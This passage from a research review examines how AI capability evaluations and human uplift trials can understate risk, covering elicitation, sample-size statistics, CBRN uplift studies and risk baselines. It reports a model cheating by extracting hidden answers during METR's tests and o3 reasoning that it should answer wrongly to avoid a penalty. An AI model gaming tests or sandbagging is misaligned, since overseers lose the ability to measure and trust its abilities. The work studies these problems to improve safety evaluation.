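Kirgis and colleagues also examined a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. They measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused the benchmark to understate this rate by nearly 50 percent for frontier agents. A developer could not have detected this from the final score alone.

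The amount of computation a test allows also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more computation than usual. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt, while this study allowed 5 million. Models could also submit answers repeatedly, and were told whether each answer was right in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

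In cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and several other areas, scores kept rising as budgets increased well beyond the usual level. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget underestimates a new model's ability more than an old one's. This is a problem for relative assessments, because a new model tested with a small budget may score no higher than an older one that the developer has judged safe, even though it would score higher with a larger budget.

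The experiment is a limited guide to what attackers could do. It included only 12 problems from the mathematics benchmark, and immediate feedback is more realistic in some fields than in others. An intruder usually finds out quickly whether an attack on a computer has worked, while a novice in a laboratory may wait weeks for a result and then not know which step failed. But McFadyen's team deliberately chose simple techniques, so a determined expert could probably get more out of the same models.

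### Barnett and Thiergart on upper bounds

To rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer needs an upper bound on its ability (a level it certainly does not exceed), not just a lower bound (a level it certainly reaches). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that current testing cannot provide an upper bound. According to the paper, testers observe a model's behaviour only with the tools, prompts and training they happened to use. Other tools or further training might turn a failure into a success, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best combination. A failed test is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

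GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a class of software flaws, in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, without retraining it, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when it had several attempts.

They add that a model can learn during a task from the material it encounters. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it lacks while doing the whole task, and separate tests of the components would not reveal this.

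The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task, because performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of techniques for drawing out models' abilities, people have repeatedly uncovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

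In practice, developers need to know what realistic attackers could get from a model before the next assessment, not the limit of everything it could ever do. The Forum advises testers to match their effort to those attackers' resources and to use versions of the model that rarely refuse. Testers should then allow for techniques to improve and treat the result as valid for a limited time. If skilled testers with these advantages fail by a wide margin, an amateur with an ordinary account will probably fail too.

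Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this. They think testing could in principle assess misuse of an existing model, provided that the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they doubt that today's testers are. The dispute over misuse is therefore mainly about whether anyone has yet justified a practical bound.

When testers fail to get a model to do something, whether the developer can conclude that attackers would also fail depends partly on who the attackers are. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not outdo a government with large resources and its own specialists. Their advantage also depends on the model's weights staying secret. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model and keep trying for years, which puts them on much the same footing as the testers.

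Companies have also published little proof of how hard they tried to elicit their models' capabilities. Stelling and colleagues graded companies on whether they justify that their elicitation matches what attackers would do. One company got half marks because it listed suitable methods in its framework, such as extra training and tool use, but did not show by experiment that they were enough or connect them to any particular attacker.

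The size of the margin is harder to settle. Project Naptime raised a success rate about 14-fold. A developer who allowed for another gain that large would have to treat a model that succeeded in just 7 percent of tests as one that might succeed nearly every time. A margin this large is usable when a model fails even easy versions of a task, but near a threshold it leaves the developer unable to rule anything out. Later scaffolds may leave less room for such large gains, and Barnett and Thiergart think that future models may need less help from special tools, though they call this very uncertain.

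The practical reply is convincing for models far below a threshold and for attackers with few resources. It is much weaker for the most capable models, which developers most need to assess. It also does little to address the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes without any human attacker. In that case, testers would have to bring out the model's abilities better than the model itself could use them, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to be sure they had done so.

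### What twenty failed attempts can rule out

Suppose that testers give a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task, all of them fail, and the attempts are independent, with the same chance of success *p* each time. The chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the 95 percent upper limit, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So at that level of confidence, the testers can rule out a success rate above about 14 percent per attempt, but not a rate of 5 percent. A model with a true rate of 5 percent would fail all 20 attempts about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

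At a success rate of 5 percent, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes is therefore compatible with a model that would almost certainly succeed for an attacker who keeps trying.

More attempts help, but slowly.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that limit |
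|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 299 | 1% | About 40% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | About 5% |

Running a test 3,000 times is practical if each run takes a minute of computing time, but not if each run needs a day of an expert's attention. A METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99 percent success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length (METR, 2026). The tasks need to be diverse because a model may fail one task every time and succeed at a slightly different one, so repeating a single task 300 times would mostly show how the model does on that task.

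Real attackers' attempts are not fully independent either. If a novice fails because of a persistent misunderstanding, the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason, so 50 attempts raise the chance of success much less than the formula implies. An attacker must also recognise a success and be able to keep trying after failures. For these reasons, the 92 percent figure is more plausible for an automated cyberattack than for laboratory work.

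This arithmetic accounts for chance in the sample but not for poor elicitation. If testers had drawn 20 buffer-overflow problems at random for GPT-4 Turbo in its original set-up, where it solved 5 percent, they could easily have seen 20 failures and reported an upper limit of 14 percent on its success rate. That limit would have been correct for the original set-up, but the model solved 71 percent in the Naptime scaffold. Running the original set-up thousands of times would have made the testers' estimate more precise, but only better elicitation could have revealed the higher rate.

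### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Cheating can undermine even the lower bound, because a success is evidence of an ability only if the model used that ability. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

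METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
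| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At 2,000 working hours a year, the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of work.

Each treatment assumes something that METR did not observe. The attempts should count as successes if the model could have done the tasks honestly, and as failures if it could not. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The suite was also near saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish between strong models, and critics such as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already called its tasks unrealistic.

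METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It reasonably based this judgement on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

A model that cheats by extracting a hidden answer from its test environment has also shown some skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems, though the result doesn't show how well it can write the software in question. An assessor of cyber risk might reasonably count the attempt as a success, while an assessor of research ability counts it as a failure. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a second run with clearer instructions might narrow the range.

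### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere, which is less safe to assume if the model can tell it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a very good result would bring a penalty.

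A few cases do not show how often models hold back on purpose, or that this has ever changed a decision about releasing a model. But they weaken the practical reply to Barnett and Thiergart, which relies on safety margins. Developers base those margins on how much better prompts and tools have improved results in the past, and such gains don't indicate how much a model might deliberately hold back. Extra attempts don't help either, since the model could fail all of them on purpose.

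Further training on examples of a task can sometimes force a model to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work when people can supply the examples, as with known types of software flaw. It would not work for abilities that people lack.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and its monitoring had caught several incidents, so METR thought that worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved in tests, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

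### Research that would make test results more informative

Shared elicitation standards would make it easier to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. AISI has written a checklist for its staff that includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and recording both negative and positive results. It wants other organisations to adopt common practices. A standard for risk assessment would also need to specify which attacker the testers represent, because a level of effort that is more than enough to represent an amateur may be far too low to represent a government.

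Developers could report their testing effort now, with little extra work. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against computation instead of reporting one score at a fixed budget, and comparing models at the same budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not found the limit. A flat curve is more reassuring, although a cap on the number of turns or some other feature of the set-up can also produce one. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. Advance registration would have been useful for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the treatment of cheating affected the result more than any other choice in the analysis. METR did have a standard method, but it gave a figure of 11.3 hours, which METR itself did not trust.

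Testers should also read the logs, which can show whether a model lacked a skill, refused, ran out of time or found the answer online. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more tests. Testers who read them will still miss some things, particularly if a model's written reasoning leaves out what matters.

Checks against real tasks are the most valuable of these and the most difficult. METR's study of software maintainers is a good template, but nobody can check a test of weapons capability against the development of an actual weapon. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, sets out principles for the next best approach. Designers should tie each task to a step on a path to harm, so that the results together provide evidence about the whole path, and should specify exactly which people they are comparing the model with. Researchers could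 then test harmless versions of the laboratory steps, including in trials with human participants, and see whether scores on the written tests predict the results.

With this information, a developer could replace "we found no evidence of a dangerous capability" with a statement that outsiders can assess. It might report that a model failed all of 300 varied attempts at 10 million tokens each, and that specialists had spent ten weeks trying to raise the score on a version that did not refuse. It could also report that the score stopped improving well before the largest token budget and that the finding expires in six months.

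## Uplift: what it means and how trials measure it

Premise 3 is that a dangerous capability gives real people uplift. The most direct way to check this is to give some people the model, withhold it from others (the control group), and count how many in each group complete the task.

Uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

*U* = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

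The baseline tools are whatever the person would have without the model under test, such as a search engine, textbooks or an older AI model. Many studies divide the first probability by the second instead:

*R* = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) / P(success with the baseline tools alone)

When success is rare, the ratio can be large even though the difference is small. Suppose a model raises the success rate on a very hard task from 0.1 to 1 percent, and on an easier task from 40 to 60 percent. The ratio is 10 for the hard task and 1.5 for the easier one. But if 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds 9 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

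The ratio is sometimes easier to apply outside the trial than the difference is. Suppose novices in a fully equipped laboratory succeed 5 percent of the time without a model and 10 percent with one, but only one would-be attacker in ten could set up such a laboratory. If the model doesn't help with setup, the rates among all would-be attackers are 0.5 and 1 percent. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 0.5. In very small trials, however, the ratio is nearly useless. With a true baseline rate of 5 percent, a control group of 10 people has about a 60 percent chance of no successes at all, which makes the ratio impossible to calculate.

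Models can also save attackers time and money without making success more likely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists one threshold based on such savings. Magic, a developer of coding models, asks whether its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

### The early planning trials

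Researchers first measured uplift by asking people to plan an attack, without carrying out any part of it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise these trials before they report a larger one for Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

In a 2024 study, RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack and randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It was weak evidence even then, because an even split would put only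 seven or eight teams in each group.

OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic's 2025 trials had only 8 to 10 people in each condition. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Gupta and colleagues list only descriptive statistics for those trials, with no significance test. The trials were still a factor in Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

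### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of the planning trials could show whether a novice would succeed at the laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus.

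An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without automatic safety filters. Both groups had already received four hours of training in using language models. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

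Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance. It was completion of all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
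| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main outcome, the group with AI models did slightly worse. The significant result in the third row covers only people who attended at least 35 sessions, so it does not compare the full randomised groups. The last row comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks and gives an 85.5 percent probability that access to AI helps at least somewhat. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a registered result, though it uses much more of the data.

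People with AI models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The exception was the last step of one of the core tasks, so the AI group's early lead did not always last to the end of a task.

The models' mistakes seem to explain part of this. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices often could not spot these errors, though a specialist might have. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques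 are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

### Why a null result rules out little

It would be easy to read "no significant difference" as "no difference", but a trial this small would usually miss a doubling of a low success rate. The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If *p*₀ is the success rate without the model, *p*₁ the rate with it and *p̄* their average, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

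*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at the usual 5 percent in a test for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the trial needs about 435 people per group.

| True effect of the model | People per group for 80% power | Power with 76 per group |
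|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 435 | About 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 141 | About 55% |
| 5% to 20% | 76 | About 80% |

With 76 people in each group, a model that doubled the success rate would produce a non-significant result about four times in five. If four people succeeded in the control group, about twelve would have to succeed in the group with the model for the difference to be significant.

Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, for which 75 people per group would have given 90 percent power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion survey in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) expected 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The core tasks were much harder than the researchers or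 forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This is higher than 20 percent partly because they tested only for an improvement, which takes less evidence than testing in both directions.

The trial ruled out an effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. From the counts of 4 in 77 and 5 in 76, a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group. This excludes the expected gain of almost 22 points by a wide margin, but a gain of 5 points remains plausible.

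The result is also some evidence against smaller effects. If the true rate with the internet alone is 5 percent, then 4 successes among 77 people are about three times as likely if the model adds nothing as if it doubles the rate. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now be about 76 percent confident that the model adds nothing. But this calculation leaves out the progress on intermediate steps, which is evidence that the model helped. The mid-2025 models probably did not transform what a novice could do in a laboratory, but we can't tell with any confidence from Hong and colleagues' data whether they helped a little or not at all.

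### Creating a plan and revising one

Amazon's trial was larger, with 527 participants, and went back to written plans. Gupta and colleagues wanted to settle in advance what would count as "material" uplift. They recruited people with a little relevant education, which for biology meant at least one college course in the life sciences but no degree in the field.

Each of the four CBRN domains had three groups of 35 to 49 participants. One group planned with the model from the start, and another planned with only the internet. The crossover group planned with only the internet on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on a second day.

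This let the team estimate separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them revise one. For creation, they compared people who had the model from the start with everyone who had planned without it. For revision, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. Subject experts graded every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

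The team counted the model as giving material uplift if the difference on any measure was statistically significant, after correction for the number of comparisons, and was at least 10 percent of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for creation and for revision. Only the radiological domain met this standard. In at least one domain, creation and revision showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a trial of only one kind of help would have been misleading.

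In every domain, experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's. The share ranged from 19 percent of plans in biology to 69 percent in chemistry, yet neither domain showed material uplift under the rule. The trial is fairly direct evidence that good answers from a model do not automatically lead to better results for its users.

The revision estimate includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours of work, because no group came back on the second day to revise its plans *without* the model. The requirement to pass on creation as well gives some protection against a resulting false alarm. But it also means that a model that greatly helped people start a plan, but didn't help them revise an existing one, would not count as giving material uplift.

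Under the rule, a model also counts as safe until a trial shows otherwise, so a company that recruited only 10 people per group would almost always find no material uplift. Amazon recruited far more. It responded to the radiological problem by training the model further and updating its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the threshold when they tested it again.

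### From plans and screens to the laboratory

A plan's grade is an expert's guess about what would happen. In Amazon's trial, technical specialists put the biological plans' average chance of successful delivery at 7 percent, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at about 25 percent. Their different expertise may explain some of this gap, but if two panels can differ more than threefold about the same plans, a grade is a poor measure of the absolute chance of success. Grades are more useful for comparing groups, provided the experts make the same errors with both. They may not, since AI can make a plan more fluent and complete on paper without making it more workable.

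Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, the novices with AI did better than the experts.

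The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a novice can get less out of a model than its benchmark score suggests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI 28 percent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Those models may be newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between novices with AI and models alone.

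*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is plausible, but comparing Zhang's 4.16 with Hong's 1.42 doesn't show that most uplift disappears in the laboratory. Both studies used models from about the same period, but they differed in much besides the kind of task. Only ten people answered Zhang's written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it in a fixed pattern, and a few of them found some benchmark questions posted online with answers. A much better test would have the same people do both kinds of task, which nobody has yet done.

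### How participants differ from attackers

Hong's volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and most studied science or engineering, so they roughly match the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's threshold. They differed from attackers in other ways, some of which push the results up and others down.

The organisers gave participants a working laboratory and everything else they needed, which removed obstacles that would stop many real attempts. But participants worked for only four hours a day, could not study in the evenings or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could spend a year on the project, buy better tools or work with a friend. People who volunteer for a paid study may also care less about finishing than an attacker committed to a cause. These differences make the trial's success rates a poor guide to those of real attackers,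 and could also change the uplift. In a longer trial, the AI group might turn its early lead into more completed tasks, or the internet group might catch up.

Someone with more training might also gain more than a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues did not find that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this only for cell culture, and they had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience. Amazon excluded more skilled people, reasoning that they could already plan an attack. That is reasonable for a threshold about novices, but it means the trial can't rule out large uplift for a graduate student.

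In cybersecurity, researchers can sometimes observe real attackers. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. This is better evidence of a real attacker using AI's help than any trial provides, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many organisations the same person would have broken into without AI.

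### Why asking users is not enough

A survey of users is much cheaper than a trial, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Hong and colleagues asked participants about this in the second week and again in the eighth. Between the two surveys, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A developer who surveyed only the participants without AI would have concluded that AI models were extremely useful for laboratory work.

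METR's 2025 trial with experienced software developers is the best-known example of the same problem. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether a developer could use AI tools. The developers took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Forecasters had also expected a substantial speed-up, according to Barry, who advised METR on the trial's statistics. They expected this even though METR had told them that only a quarter of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool. The actual share was 44 percent.

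AI tools may no longer slow developers down, because both the tools and people's skill with them have changed since then, but the result shows that users can be wrong even about the direction of an effect on their own work. METR therefore had good reason to give little weight to the Anthropic staff who said that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Self-reports are likely to be even less accurate for uplift in dangerous tasks, because someone who has only planned an experiment never learns whether it would have succeeded, whereas developers at least see whether their code works.

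### Ten small steps

Every measure of uplift depends on a baseline, and developers disagree on which to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. A new model's marginal risk is the difference between its risk and that of the chosen baseline.

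Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 5 percent of the time without AI, and a company will not release a model that adds more than 5 percentage points. It then develops ten models, each of which adds 2 points over the one before. If the company compares each model with its predecessor, it will release all ten, and novices will end up succeeding 25 percent of the time, an increase of 20 points, or four times the limit. If it compares every model with the original 5 percent, it will not release the third, which would bring the rate to 11 percent.

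Expressing uplift as a ratio makes this worse. The first release multiplies the success rate by 1.4, but the tenth raises it from 23 to 25 percent, a factor of less than 1.1, so later models look safer even as the total danger grows.

A moving baseline also makes uplift much harder to detect. The sample-size formula above gives these figures for the ten releases:

| Comparison | Change in success rate | People per group for 80% power |
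|---|---|---|
| First release with no AI | 5% to 7% | About 2,200 |
| Third release with no AI | 5% to 11% | About 320 |
| Tenth release with the ninth | 23% to 25% | About 7,200 |
| Tenth release with no AI | 5% to 25% | About 50 |

A trial with 50 people per group could easily detect the combined uplift from the ten models. A company that compared each release only with the one before it would need thousands of people per trial to detect the uplift. With a realistic number, it would probably report no significant uplift ten times in a row.

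*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the phrase "boiling frog" for this danger, in which risk rises undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that it is especially serious for models with published weights, where each release could be used to justify the next.

### The case for comparing with existing models

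A pre-AI baseline can also mislead. Suppose anyone can download a model that already brings novices to 25 percent, and a company is about to release another that does the same. Compared with a world without AI, the new model adds 20 points. But keeping it off the market would protect almost nobody, because an attacker could use the old one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight release adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get.

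Companies have written versions of the same argument into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. Stelling and colleagues marked it down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify a release without giving a method.

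Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning safely. A company often doesn't know how capable a rival's model is or what undisclosed safeguards it has. A second dangerous model can also add to the risk even if it is no better than the first, because it may reach more users or someone may combine the strengths of the two. And if every company relaxes its safeguards when one rival does, a single careless company can lower the standard for all. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

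These objections are strongest when the comparison is with a rival's closed model, which the rival can still withdraw or protect better. They are weaker when the comparison is with a model whose weights are public, because anyone can test that model and nobody can withdraw it. Even then, the comparison shows only whether holding back one more model would help, not whether the present level of risk is acceptable. If earlier releases already let novices succeed 25 percent of the time, the finding that a new model adds nothing is a reason to look for other protections, such as screening the sale of materials.

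A developer therefore needs both baselines. The comparison with no AI shows how far the total has risen, and it is the right one for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The comparison with existing models shows how much a particular safeguard would achieve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use, and recommends that they do, which would take almost no effort.

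### Trials that could rule uplift out

A trial could make both comparisons at once by giving one group no AI, a second group the best model already available, and a third the new model. The organisers should keep the no-AI group in every later trial, with the same tasks and recruitment rules, so that small increases from one model to the next don't add up unnoticed.

A control group without AI will become harder to maintain. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and Hong and colleagues had to block these along with the chatbots. Four of their 76 control participants still reported occasional use of AI for study. As more people come to depend on AI for ordinary work, a group that suddenly has to do without it may perform worse than people did before AI existed, which would make uplift look larger than it is. Reusing the results of an old control group would avoid this, but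 any change in the volunteers or the laboratory could then look like an effect of the model.

Sample size is a more immediate problem. A two-group trial needs 870 people to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent. If each had the same 39 sessions as Hong's participants, they would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with under 24,000 in the original trial. One site could hardly finish that while the models were still current. Several laboratories could share the work if they used one protocol and pooled their results. Comparing results between laboratories would also show whether the effect depends on local staff, equipment or volunteers.

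Measuring intermediate outcomes would reduce the number of people a trial needs. In cell culture, where over half of both groups succeeded, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Hong and colleagues observed. A trial could record how far each person gets and how long each step takes, as theirs did. The organisers could also name the most important steps in advance, but they would have to check that progress on those steps predicts completion. Participants could write a plan before they start, so that researchers could see whether the people whose plans experts rate highly are the ones who later succeed.

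The most useful change to the analysis would be to reverse the burden of proof. The organisers would set the largest tolerable uplift beforehand and clear the model only if the upper end of the 95 percent interval fell below that limit. The mid-2025 models in Hong's trial would have passed with a limit of 10 percentage points but not with a limit of 5, because the interval reaches about 7. If a model really adds nothing to a 5 percent success rate, a trial with about 300 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point rise.

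## From uplift to expected harm

A trial can show that a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, but not how many people would use that help in an attack or how much harm they would do. Premise 4, that the uplift makes the risk unacceptable, depends on those further facts. A risk model sets them out step by step, often with numbers. The simplest kind multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h*

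*N* is the number of people in a position to attempt an attack, *a* is each person's chance of attempting one in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a successful attempt.

A capability evaluation helps estimate only *s*, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that 100 million people could attempt an attack, one in 10 million of them tries each year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success kills 100,000 people. Expected deaths are then 10,000 a year, and a model that doubles the success rate adds 10,000 more. If only one person in a billion tries each year, the same uplift adds 100 deaths a year. Two assessors who agree about the AI model can therefore differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the risk because they disagree about how many people will try.

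Even *s* covers more than an evaluation usually tests. An attacker who can do the laboratory work must also obtain materials, avoid the police and release the pathogen. If an attack has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, *s* is 12.5 percent. A model that makes one step certain raises *s* to 25 percent, so three in four attempts still fail.

Defences reduce the same product. In the first example, a defence that stops half of all attempts prevents 5,000 deaths a year before the uplift and 10,000 after it, so it becomes more valuable as models improve. A model may also change factors that an uplift trial does not measure, by making attacks cheaper (raising *N*), more tempting (*a*) or deadlier (*h*).

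### The GovAI estimate for biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates these factors for one kind of attack, in which "lone wolves" start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Lone wolves are individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, left out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so he regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk.

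Righetti divided potential attackers by education and estimated the inputs for each group.

| Input (central estimate) | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of managing the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of then overcoming practical obstacles, such as detection | 67% | 26% | 26% |
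| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Multiplying down the first column gives a 0.6 percent chance per year of an attack by someone with a PhD. The other two groups add about 0.2 percentage points. Righetti estimates that an attack has a 20 percent chance of growing into an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent, or one in roughly 600 years. His own figure is 0.15 percent, from 100,000 simulations that each drew every input from a range.

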